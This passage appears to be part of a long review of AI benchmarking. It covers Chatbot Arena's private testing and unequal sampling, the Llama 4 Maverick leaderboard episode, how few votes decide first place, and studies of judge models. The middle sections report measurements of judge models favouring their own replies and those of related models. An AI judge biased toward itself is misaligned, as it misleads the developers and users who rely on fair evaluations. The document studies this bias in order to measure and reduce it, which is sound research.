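How much this matters depends on σ, the standard error of a score. Arena's scores work like chess ratings, in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. By a rough calculation, a score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models would gain about 14 points from luck. Arena estimated the gain at around 11 points, which would raise a model's chance of beating an equal opponent from 50% to 51.6%, and said the gain disappears as new votes arrive.

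Singh and colleagues simulated a much larger effect, about 50 points from 20 versions, which implies a standard deviation of about 27 points. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen this spread arbitrarily rather than measuring it on the site. An earlier claim of about 100 points from 10 versions, which still appears in one of the paper's summaries, would need an even wider spread.

The researchers also ran two small tests on the real site. Two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in four. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them, and that gap is less likely to be due to chance.

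Arena is probably right that luck alone adds little once a model has thousands of votes. Most of the advantage of testing many versions comes from real differences between them. Arena considers this a benefit, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That defence works if the version voters prefer is also the best for other purposes. If that version wins because it suits Arena visitors' tastes, new votes from similar visitors will not correct the score.

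Even a ranking with no private tests somewhat overstates how good its top models are. Sorting models by score selects for good luck as well as ability, as *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out, so the model in first place has on average been luckier than the rest.

The two sides also disagreed about whether private testing was fair. Singh and colleagues called it an unstated policy and found no private tests by academic labs. Arena replied that it had published the policy in March 2024, that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for, and that large labs submit more because they build more. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI.

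### Unequal sampling and data

Some models also appeared in far more battles than others. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while one from the startup Reka appeared in at most 3.3%. Arena said it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve visitors' experience.

Extra battles make a model's score more precise but don't raise it by themselves. Retiring models is a more serious problem for the ranking. Singh and colleagues found that the site had almost stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models, although it listed only 47 as retired. Retired models keep the scores they earned on earlier prompts, but the prompts change. The share of prompts in Russian, for example, grew from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the models'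 order in the ranking. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) reports that voters' standards have also risen. In reply to Singh and colleagues, Arena promised to mark retired models clearly.

Battles also give developers data, because a developer that hosts its own model sees every prompt the site sends to it. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. Arena disputed a figure of 8.8% for open models and gave 40.9% instead, because the lower figure left out models such as Llama, whose weights anyone can download.

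This disagreement was mostly about definitions. The revised paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models with only open weights. Together these make 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure. Neither side's total changes the estimate that two companies received about two-fifths of the data.

Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Singh and colleagues disclosed that Cohere had models on the leaderboard and that they began the study after one of those models seemed to appear too rarely. Arena earns money from the developers it ranks. Its paid evaluation service had reached 100 million dollars in annualised revenue by June 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*.

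### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released its Llama 4 models on April 5, 2025, and one of them, Maverick, placed second in the human ranking, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the model on the leaderboard was not the one people could download. Meta's announcement credited the score of 1417 to an "experimental chat version". Willison first reported the ranking without this detail in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, then added that he had missed it.

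Arena responded within days with a statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, saying that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised for human preference. It also published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and added the downloadable version to the site. The downloadable version ranked 32nd by April 12, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

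The fall of 30 places overstates the difference in quality, since many of the models in between had nearly equal scores. The released Maverick was also fairly strong for its time. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page ranks it 15th of the 101 models the research group was tracking when Maverick was released, on an index that combines many benchmarks.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said the Llama 4 results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

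The votes for the experimental version probably reflected visitors' genuine preference for its replies. The mistake was to treat them as evidence about a different model. The episode also shows that developers can tune a model for human voters as well as for an automated judge, so using human votes doesn't remove the incentive to optimise for the test.

### How few votes can change first place

The top of the human ranking can depend on very few votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, looked for the smallest set of results whose removal would put a different competitor first. Their method estimates how much each result affects the gap between two competitors, removes the most influential results, and recalculates the ranking to confirm that the order changes.

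| Ranking | Who judged | Results removed to change first place |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 (0.003%) |
| NBA basketball | – | 17 of 109,892 (0.015%) |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 (0.018%) |
| MT-Bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 (1.67%) |
| MT-Bench | People | 92 of 3,355 (2.74%) |

In the two decisive Chatbot Arena votes, GPT-4-1106-preview, then in second place, lost to much weaker models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing those votes moved it into first place, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview.

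Upsets have so much influence because the Bradley–Terry fit responds to the difference between the result and the predicted chance of winning. If a model with a 95% chance of winning loses, the difference is 0.95. A loss to an equal opponent gives a difference of 0.5, so the upset counts for almost twice as much.

This test finds the worst case, and it does not mean that two careless visitors would usually decide the ranking. The two GPT-4 versions were practically tied, so a reader who checked their confidence intervals would not have put much weight on which came first. The basketball result shows that other large rankings with close leaders are similarly fragile. However, some leaderboards failed a stricter version of the test, in which a model that was alone in first place after accounting for confidence intervals lost that position when the researchers removed a small share of votes.

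Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench was more stable because it used expert voters and carefully written questions. But it also compared only six models, with wider gaps between them, which may explain much of the difference. Neither human votes nor a judge's verdicts were consistently more fragile.

Deliberate manipulation is a separate risk. Huang and colleagues cite earlier research in which a few hundred false votes among 1.7 million were enough to change the top ranks. In another study they cite, replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

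The scores are still close together. In the ranking for November 9 to 15, 2026, two versions of Google's Gemini 4 led with 1526 and 1522 points, a gap small enough to count as a tie, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly report. The model in 28th place had 1482. On Arena's scale, the leader would beat it in only about 56% of decided votes.

### What Arena has changed

Arena adopted some of the paper's proposals. If a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena's 2025 *Leaderboard Policy* treated the released model's score as provisional until it had received 2,000 new votes after release. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records a broader rule from September 2025, under which the score of any anonymously tested model is marked preliminary until it has enough new votes. Collecting new votes deals with scores that were high by luck, but not with versions that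 suit Arena's voters in particular.

Other changes affect which votes count:

- In July 2025, Arena strengthened two existing filters. One limits repeated prompts and removes about 10% of votes, and the other removes conversations in which users try to make a model reveal its identity.
- The same month, it gave less weight to battles between models that appear often, to offset unequal sampling.
- In September 2025, it began removing votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns.
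- In May 2026, it began counting votes from ordinary chats that the site had turned into battles. In these votes, people favoured the reply on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies, so Arena added terms to the Bradley–Terry model to correct for both.

The last change is a reminder that people, like judge models, can have a position bias.

A case like Maverick would now break Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. A developer who wants a score for a model before its public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. Under the policy, Arena also keeps a public list of retired models.

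Arena has not met Singh and colleagues' two main demands, which were to publish every score, including those of unreleased versions, and to cap the number of versions a company can test at once, for example at three. Arena still lets developers test multiple versions, shares the results with them privately and allows them to withdraw an unreleased model during testing. It also still gives them conversation data from those tests.

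### What agreement with the votes can validate

The human ranking is the right measure of which chatbots Arena's visitors prefer. A judge that reproduces it across many ordinary models is a reasonable substitute, at least for models that are far apart. But the judge can't be validated on differences that the votes don't resolve. If two models are four points apart, for example, a judge that reverses their order isn't clearly wrong.

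Agreement with the votes is much weaker evidence that a judge rewards correct answers. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) summarises research finding that preference votes mostly reflect how helpful a reply seems and do little to enforce accuracy, honesty or safety. In Feuer and colleagues' data, the votes correlated at 0.68 with HELM, so a judge that copied the votes perfectly would have the same correlation.

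An imperfect judge could do better or worse. If a judge's scores correlate with the votes at a, and the votes correlate with a test of correctness at b, then the judge's correlation with that test must lie between

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

With Arena-Hard's 0.81 for a and HELM's 0.68 for b, the range is 0.12 to 0.98, and the actual figure was 0.40. A respectable correlation with human votes is therefore very weak evidence of how well a judge tracks correctness, which only a direct comparison can measure.

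Agreement between judges and voters also cannot reveal a weakness they share. If both like confident answers, a model that learns to sound more confident will rise in both rankings, and the correlation between them will stay high, with or without style control. The developer still needs to test the model on questions with known answers to find out whether it has become more accurate.

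## 2024 to 2026: Judges favour their own and related models

Judge models tend to favour their own replies, and sometimes replies from models trained on their output. Early measurements exaggerated this bias because they counted ordinary judging mistakes as favouritism. A 2026 reanalysis that corrected for such mistakes removed about 90% of the measured effect. The remaining bias was mostly in certain judges, often the larger ones. Even a small bias towards related models can change the ranking of closely matched models.

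### When a judge is right to prefer itself

Self-preference means a judge favours its own replies more than their quality warrants. Counting how often a judge picks its own replies doesn't measure this, because a strong model's replies may be better. The inconclusive 2023 test of self-enhancement had the same problem.

Suppose a judge compares its own replies with another model's on 100 prompts.

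| | Own reply better | Own reply worse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Judge picks itself | 63 | 15 | 78 |

The judge picks its own reply on 78 prompts, but its reply is better on only 70, so the excess is 8. That excess is the difference between the 15 prompts where the judge wrongly picks its own reply and the 7 where it wrongly rejects it. If it had made 15 mistakes of each kind, the excess would be zero.

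Researchers therefore look at the prompts where the judge's own reply is worse. Here the judge picks its own reply on 15 of those 30 prompts. A judge that couldn't tell the replies apart and guessed would also pick its own half the time, so this result doesn't show favouritism on its own.

### Do judges recognise their own text?

The claim that models recognise and favour their own writing goes back to *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, in which Panickssery and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 judge summaries of news articles. In one test, a judge had to say whether it had written a summary. In another, it scored summaries from 1 to 5. If GPT-4 gave its own summary 3.0 and Claude 2's summary of the same article 2.0, the researchers recorded 2/(2 + 3), or 0.4, for Claude's summary. A value below 0.5 meant the judge preferred its own summary.

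Without special training, GPT-4 and Llama 2 could identify their own text with some success. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 examples raised their accuracy above 90%. The better a fine-tuned model was at recognising its own summaries, the more it favoured them, and the relationship was roughly linear. Further experiments ruled out some simple alternative explanations.

This is reasonable evidence that training a model to recognise its own text can make it favour that text. It is weaker evidence that an ordinary judge works this way, since a judge can favour its own replies without recognising them. For example, a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's post about *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* argues that a judge must in effect answer the question itself and compare the results. Two runs of the same model are more likely to agree than runs of two different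 models, so the judge is more likely to mark its own answer correct, even when it's wrong.

Judges may also favour text whose wording is familiar to them. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that judges gave higher ratings than people did to text with low perplexity, meaning text the judge could easily predict, whether or not the judge had written it. This would also help explain a preference for related models, whose wording is likely to be familiar.

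### Separating bias from quality

The most direct way to control for the quality of the replies is to compare the judge's choices with people's. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* did this and found the strongest bias in GPT-4, which sometimes chose its own reply when people preferred one from Vicuna-13B, a much weaker model.

Because human labels are expensive, *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used "gold" judgments from other models instead. Three models unrelated to those under test voted on each pair of replies, and the majority verdict was used as the measure of true quality. If a judge gives its own replies a 60% win rate and the gold judges give them 50%, the ten-point difference counts as self-preference. The method is cheap enough to use on thousands of replies, but it also counts as bias any preference that the judge doesn't share with the gold judges.

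Another approach is to keep only pairs of roughly equal quality, for example replies that score almost the same against several reference models. An unbiased judge should then pick its own reply about half the time. However, a judge's choice depends most on things like position and length when the replies are this close, so the result may not apply to pairs with a clear winner.

*Play Favorites* (2025) found that some models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave higher scores to their own replies and to those of models from the same company than the replies' quality would explain. Nine models replied to almost 600 prompts, and human experts and the same nine models rated the replies on six criteria. The study used a regression that allowed for some judges being stricter than others.

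None of these methods fully accounts for guessing by the judge. A model that answers a question badly may also lack the knowledge to judge other answers to it. It will then choose its own bad answer fairly often, but it would do the same with another model's bad answer.

### A control for poor judging

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing comparison. They took questions where the judge's own reply was worse than a reference reply and recorded the probability that the judge voted for its own. They then replaced the judge's reply with another model's reply that had also lost to the reference, and had the same judge vote again. For example, if the judge votes for its own bad reply 50% of the time and for the other model's bad reply 45% of the time, only five percentage points can be self-preference.

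They applied this control to four earlier experimental setups, covering 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 comparisons. The results for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models on AlpacaEval's prompts show how much the control matters. In this table, the difference is the judge's votes for itself minus its votes for other models.

| Judge | Votes for its own worse reply | Votes for other models' worse replies | Difference (points) |
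|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37.6% | 32.7% | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 24.9% | 15.7% | 9.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 |

By the old measure, the smallest judge was the most biased and the largest was the least. Adding the control almost reverses this order. The smallest judge performed close to chance, whoever had written the reply. The largest was much better at rejecting bad replies, but it was more than twice as likely to accept a bad reply when the reply was its own.

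Across all the experiments, only 51% of the earlier findings, each for one judge on one dataset, stayed statistically significant. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, leaving 10.4%. The paper's abstract reads as if the surviving findings carried 89.6% of the effect, but the main text gives that figure as the reduction. The individual results support the main text, since the average reduction across all datasets except the news summaries is almost exactly 89.6%.

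Judges varied widely around that average. On MMLU, Llama 3.3 70B was 23.3 points more likely to vote for its own wrong answers than for other models' wrong answers, while Llama 3.2 3B was 12.6 points less likely. These differences partly cancel in an average, so a developer who uses one judge needs the figure for that judge.

The control weakened the original claim most. In a version of the news-summary experiment, GPT-4 was 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for its own worse summaries than for other models' worse summaries. GPT-3.5 showed a similar pattern. The results come from only 59 to 173 summaries per judge and dataset, and GPT-5 supplied the quality labels. The other models' summaries may also have been somewhat better than the judge's own, even though both had lost to the reference. The test therefore doesn't support the claim that GPT-4 favoured its own summaries, though it doesn't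 prove a bias against them either.

In one of several checks on the matching, Roytburg and colleagues used only replies that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were similar, though less precise. This suggests that the remaining self-preference isn't just the judge agreeing with its own answer, since the other model had given that answer too. It could still reflect familiar wording or reasoning.

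The control could also subtract some of the real bias if some of the comparison replies come from models closely related to the judge and the judge favours those too. Most of the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the effect in current judges is uncertain.

Earlier work had recommended asking judges to reason step by step to reduce self-preference. Under the control, this helped in some cases, but the Qwen judges tended to favour their own answers more when they reasoned this way.

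### Preference leakage

A judge may also favour a model trained on the judge's replies. Developers often use a strong model to write training examples for a smaller one, and strong models are also the usual judges. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) called this bias "preference leakage" in their paper of the same name.

The researchers used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B as both teachers and judges. Each teacher answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate copy of a small model (the student) on each teacher's answers. Two judges then compared their two students' replies to the prompts in Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

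This design controls for differences in quality between the students. Both judges see the same replies, so if one student is better, both should favour it. Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a 60% win rate against Gemini's student, while Gemini gives GPT-4o's student only 40%. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is a fifth higher, an excess of 20%. The leakage score is the average of each judge's excess for its own student.

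| The two teachers and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

If two students are equally good, a score of 23.6% means that each judge gives its own student about 62% of the wins, which is a large gap. The third pair shows almost no gap, so leakage doesn't always occur. GPT-4o and Llama may write in similar ways, which would make their students hard to tell apart.

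Leakage was weaker when the teacher was less closely related to the judge. In the Mistral experiments, the leakage score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the teacher was another model in the judge's series, and to 2.8% when it came from a different series by the same company. The score was also much lower, at 5.2%, when the students learned from pairs of better and worse replies instead of imitating the teacher's answers.

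The judges were poor at identifying their students' replies, so they probably did not need to recognise the replies to favour them. A developer can easily avoid using a model to judge itself, but leakage is hard to guard against because anyone comparing models from several companies may not know whose output the models were trained on.

In a later study, *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026), models with different trained personalities scored the same stories. A judge's personality affected its scores, but judges only slightly favoured stories by models that shared their personality or model family. Google's October 2026 guidance still lists higher scores for related models among the risks of automated judging, according to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026).

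### Judges against voters in 2026

*Self-Preference of AI Judges* (Arena, September 30, 2026) compared judge models with Arena's human voters. The judges preferred their own responses 70% more often than people did, so if people chose a model's reply in 40% of its battles, that model would choose it in 68%.

The result points the same way as the earlier studies, but such a figure depends heavily on how ties are handled. If people call 40% of battles a tie and split the rest evenly, each side wins 30%. An unbiased judge that never calls a tie would pick its own reply 50% of the time, which is 67% more often than people do. The 70% is therefore strong evidence of self-preference only if the comparison leaves out ties, or if the judges call them about as often as voters do.

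Voters aren't a perfect measure of quality either. A judge may pick a model's replies more often than voters do because it spots mistakes in the competing replies that voters miss. One could test for this by checking whether other capable judges also pick that model's replies more often than voters do, which is the same logic as Roytburg and colleagues' control.

### Hiding who wrote a reply

Arena-Hard withholds the models' names from the judge, so any remaining clues to authorship are in the replies. Researchers have tried to disguise these clues by rewriting the replies.

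Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested self-preference on reading comprehension questions, which have correct answers. The slides of *Self Preference Undermines LM Evaluation* (2025) show a question of this kind, which asks how a ship in a science-fiction story found its way through an alien cosmos. The choices include that the crew calculated the route and that they sighted alien stars. Each model gives an answer with a reason, and a judge then compares two replies, one of them its own.

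Replacing a few words with synonyms reduced self-preference, but the preference returned when the researchers also evened out the style of the two replies. This is probably because rewriting doesn't change the answer or the argument. If the judge's own answer was that the crew calculated the route, for example, it will probably still agree with that claim in different words. That agreement may even influence its choice more when the styles match.

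Some of the bias that obfuscation is meant to remove may not exist. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to this reading test, only one of three judges, Llama 4 Scout, favoured its own wrong answers over other models', by 6.5 points. Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B favoured their own wrong answers less than other models'.

Rewriting also causes a problem on Arena-Hard 2.0, because the benchmark includes creative writing. Wording is a large part of what the judge is supposed to assess in a poem, and paraphrasing changes it. A light rewrite may be worthwhile for factual questions, where a script or a person can check that the meaning hasn't changed.

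### How a small bonus changes a ranking

The self-preference that remains after the control is often only a few points, but that can be enough to reorder models with similar scores. If a judge were five points more likely to vote for a related model's reply when it is worse than the baseline's, but no more likely when it is better, a model near the middle of the scale would gain about 2.5 points in win rate, because it loses about half its comparisons. Five points is about the size of the effect for Qwen 2.5 7B's own replies on AlpacaEval.

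| Model | Related to the judge? | Fair score | Score with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 53.0 | 53.0 |
| B | No | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| C | Yes | 51.0 | 53.5 |
| D | No | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| E | Yes | 49.0 | 51.5 |

Model C moves from third place to first, and E overtakes D. Spearman's correlation between the fair and biased orders of these five models is 0.6. But if they are part of a ranking of 20 models and the other 15 keep their places, the correlation is 0.994. A benchmark's ranking could therefore agree very closely with the human ranking and still favour models related to the judge wherever scores are close. The same bonus would not change the order of models that are 20 points apart.

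Using a baseline from the judge's own family doesn't remove that family's advantage. On the hard prompts of Arena-Hard 2.0, the default judge, GPT-4.1, compares every model with o3-mini, another OpenAI model. If GPT-4.1 favours OpenAI's replies, other companies' models lose points because the baseline gets a bonus. When an OpenAI model is under test, both replies get the bonus and it roughly cancels out. Switching to an unrelated baseline would shift all the scores but leave OpenAI's models with about the same advantage over the others, which is one argument for using a panel of judges from different companies.

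## 2025 to 2026: Audits of Arena-Hard's criteria, baseline and repeatability

An Arena-Hard score depends on the judge's biases, the judge's instructions, the choice of baseline and chance. Researchers audited the last three factors in 2025 and 2026. They found that some judges' overall verdicts barely follow from their own scores on separate criteria, that a very strong baseline makes much of the benchmark uninformative, and that rerunning the same setup changes a fifth of the outcomes on single prompts. Averaging over hundreds of prompts removes much of this noise, so the scores can still separate models that are far apart, but they are less reliable for ordering close models and poor for labelling single replies.

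### Do verdicts follow from the criteria?

If a judge bases its overall verdict on stated criteria, its scores on those criteria should predict the verdict. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*. They used Arena-Hard's original 500 prompts and the five criteria from Feuer's 2024 study. For each pair of replies, the judge compared the two on each criterion, using a five-level scale, and then gave an overall verdict.

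The researchers fitted a regression to these verdicts:

overall = β₀ + β₁ · correctness + β₂ · completeness + β₃ · safety + β₄ · conciseness + β₅ · style + error.

The β values are the weights that best reproduce the judge's overall verdicts. R² is the share of variation in those verdicts that the criteria explain. A more flexible version added squares and products of the scores so that, for example, an error could count for more in an unsafe reply. This raised R² by only two to four percentage points. The table shows what remained unexplained.

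| Judge | Unexplained variation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0% to 60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4% to 90.5% |

Unexplained variation may not be error, because the instructions told the judge to decide how much each criterion should matter for the task at hand. A judge might sensibly give the most weight to correctness on a coding question and to style on a poem. The regression uses one set of weights for all prompts, so it counts this reweighting as a failure to follow the criteria.

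Missing verdicts also inflated some of the figures. When the researchers' software could not find a verdict in the judge's output, it recorded a tie. In the two settings used for the table, this happened to 13% to 17% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's criterion scores. But missing verdicts can't account for the result for QwQ-32B, which left more than half the variation unexplained in a setting where only 0.8% of its scores were missing.

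The four judges were small or old, and none was an official Arena-Hard judge. Feuer and colleagues asked them for separate scores, which Arena-Hard's default prompt, printed in full by Yorke, doesn't do. They also forbade the judges to write their own answers first, a step the default prompt requires. Their results are good evidence that weaker judges apply a list of criteria inconsistently, but little evidence of how GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4.1 behaves under the default prompt.

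### Criteria that rise and fall together

Feuer and colleagues also found correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria. As in the 2024 study, a judge that prefers a reply may be giving it high marks on every criterion. If so, a developer could not use the separate scores to find out why a model won.

Part of this correlation would appear even with a perfect judge. The models in that test ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4. A model that can barely write a sentence will do badly on correctness, completeness and style at once. According to the judge's instructions, short answers also typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness, which would increase the correlation between those two scores.

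The criteria agreed closely with each other but predicted some judges' overall verdicts badly. This is probably because the correlations compare scores for whole models, in which the noise from single prompts averages out, while the regression predicts one verdict at a time.

### Does Bradley–Terry scoring hide uncertainty?

Feuer and colleagues converted GPT-4o mini's verdicts into Arena-Hard scores and found that the five criteria explained almost all the variance in those scores (R² = 0.998). They concluded that the Bradley–Terry model hides the judge's inconsistency and makes the ranking look more stable than it is.

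Plain averaging would have had nearly the same effect as the Bradley–Terry model. If the 26% of variation that GPT-4o mini left unexplained is random and independent from prompt to prompt, averaging over 500 prompts divides it by 500, leaving about 0.05%. If half of the explained 74% comes from lasting differences between models, averaging preserves that 37%, and the R² for the averages is 37/37.05, or 0.999. Even if a judge left 90% unexplained and lasting differences accounted for only 5%, the R² would be about 0.97.

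The small number of models also makes a high R² easy to reach. The test had about a dozen, and the converted data seem to contain one score for each. With 12 models, replacing the five criteria with random numbers would still give an R² of about 0.45 on average. The flexible formula has 20 terms and a constant, so it can fit any dozen scores perfectly, which makes its reported R² of 1.000 uninformative.

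The claim is partly right, because a smooth final ranking does not show how erratic the individual verdicts were. Averaging also leaves the judge's consistent biases in the scores.

Scoring each criterion in a separate request greatly changed the models' scores but largely preserved their order, which is further evidence that rankings are more robust than the underlying scores.

### Which model makes a good baseline?

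Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested the other fixed part of the benchmark, the baseline. They had five open-weight judges compare every pair of 22 models on Arena-Hard 2.0, which produced 866,250 judgments. They then treated each model in turn as the baseline, ranked the models using only the comparisons that involved it, and checked the result against the ranking from all pairs.

With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the rankings produced with different baselines had an average Kendall correlation of 0.90 with the all-pairs ranking. A Kendall correlation of τ means that two rankings agree on the order of a share (1 + τ)/2 of the pairs, so the average agreement was 95%. The correlation was highest with Gemma 3 27B as the baseline (0.957) and lowest with o3, the strongest model in the set (0.818). Baselines near the middle of the ranking generally gave higher correlations than those at either end. In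 a smaller test on AlpacaEval, the correlation was 0.60 with the old and weak Falcon 40B and up to 0.96 with the best baselines.

A very strong baseline does badly because it beats everyone. When two models both lose to it, the prompt gives no information about which of them is better, and o3 beat all the other models on about 500 of the 750 prompts. Suppose 21 models face a baseline and k of them win on a given prompt. If the judge only declares winners and losers, that prompt separates k × (21 − k) of the 210 pairs:

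- If 10 models win, it separates 110 pairs, or 52%.
- If 2 models win, it separates 38 pairs, or 18%.
- If none wins, it separates no pairs.

Arena-Hard's five-level verdicts recover some information because they distinguish a slight loss from a clear one. With those differences counted, each prompt separated an average of 45% of pairs of models when o3 was the baseline and 61% when o3-mini was, the highest share for any baseline.

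The audit supports Arena-Hard 2.0's use of o3-mini as the baseline for hard prompts, at least for these models. The ranking based on comparisons with o3-mini correlated with the all-pairs ranking at 0.948. But newer models beat o3-mini on most prompts, and a baseline that nearly always wins or nearly always loses is uninformative, so the baseline has to change as the models do.

With at least eight models, a trial on only ten prompts predicted how informative each candidate baseline would be on the full set, with a correlation above 0.91. For two or three models, Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing the models directly, without an outside baseline, because comparing three models with one another takes no more judgments than comparing each with a fourth.

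### How many prompts are enough?

The prompts that fail to separate two models also reduce the benchmark's statistical power, its chance of detecting a real difference. Suppose models A and B get different verdicts against the baseline on some prompts, and A gets the better one on 55% of them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call this a five-point edge. They calculated how many such prompts a test would need to detect the edge 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of finding one when the models are equal:

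n = ((1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05)² ≈ 617.

The normal distribution gives 1.645 for the 5% risk and 0.842 for the 80% chance. The 1.645 multiplies the standard deviation of one result when the models are equal, and the 0.842 multiplies the standard deviation of one result when A has its edge.

Only prompts that separate the two models count towards the 617. With o3-mini as the baseline, 61% do, so the benchmark needs 617/0.61, or about 1,012 prompts. With o3 it needs about 1,372. Arena-Hard 2.0 has 750. Detecting a ten-point edge takes only 251 prompts with o3-mini or 341 with o3.

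A test that also uses the size of each difference needs somewhat fewer prompts. For an average baseline, it reduced the number needed to detect a five-point edge from 1,143 to 930, which is still too many.

The shortfall is less serious than it sounds, because doubling the edge cuts the number of prompts needed to a quarter. With o3-mini as the baseline, about 458 of the 750 prompts separate a typical pair, which is enough to detect an edge of 5.8 points. At that edge, model A does better than model B on a net 7% of all prompts. The gap in win rate is then seven points if each difference is a win against a loss, or 3.5 points if each is a win against a tie. The benchmark can usually detect gaps of about that size, but a gain of one or two points is very weak evidence that a model has improved.

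### Why agreement with people fell

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also compared the ranking produced with each baseline to the human ranking of September 2025. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the Kendall correlation averaged 0.48, so the judge and the voters ordered about 74% of model pairs the same way. In the 2024 validation, Li and colleagues had reported a correlation of 0.80, or 90% of pairs.

The use of a baseline explains little of the fall. Even when DeepSeek-V3 compared every pair of models, its ranking correlated with the human one at only 0.495, and the best of the five judges reached 0.514. A poor choice of baseline can lower the correlation, though. It was 0.324 with o3 as the baseline and 0.581 with Qwen3 32B, the best choice. The correlation varied less between the five judges when each compared every pair, from 0.333 to 0.514.

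Almost everything else differed between the two checks. The 2024 check used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, 20 models from that time and a human ranking based on English prompts. The later check used open-weight judges, newer models, the new prompts, including the creative-writing set, and scores from the general text leaderboard. No experiment has separated the effects of these differences.

The whole fall in correlation could occur without any change in the judge if the models were closer in quality. Suppose a judge agrees with people on 97% of pairs that clearly differ in quality but on only 60% of close pairs. If 80% of the pairs clearly differ, it agrees on 90% overall and its Kendall correlation is 0.79. If only 40% do, it agrees on 75% and the correlation is 0.50. A benchmark's correlation with human preferences therefore depends on which models it compares, so the 2024 figure is weak evidence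 about how well a different judge ranks a closer set of models.

### When preferences form circles

Ranking models through a baseline also assumes that the judge's preferences are transitive, meaning that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on AlpacaEval in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* by having a judge compare three models' replies to the same instruction, in both orders. GPT-4 Turbo's preferences were inconsistent on 4.0% of instructions when the models clearly differed in strength and on 8.5% when all three were close. GPT-3.5 Turbo's were inconsistent on 21% to 23%, however far apart the models were. This is only slightly better than the 25% expected from flipping a coin for each pair, since two of the eight possible sets of verdicts are circular.

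Position bias caused some of the circular preferences. They were more common on instructions where swapping the order of the replies changed the judge's preference more. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but produced more circular preferences.

Other researchers have measured transitivity on long answers to questions (*LFQA-HP-1M*, 2026), on several systems' outputs for the same document (*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, 2026) and on replies to MT-Bench and Arena-Hard prompts (Wang, Song and colleagues, *TrustJudge*, 2025).

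| Study | Replies in each test | Judge | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 3 | GPT-4 Turbo | 4.0% to 8.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | 3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 21% to 23% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | 3 | GPT-4o | 4.7% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | 3 | Llama 4 | 12.2% |
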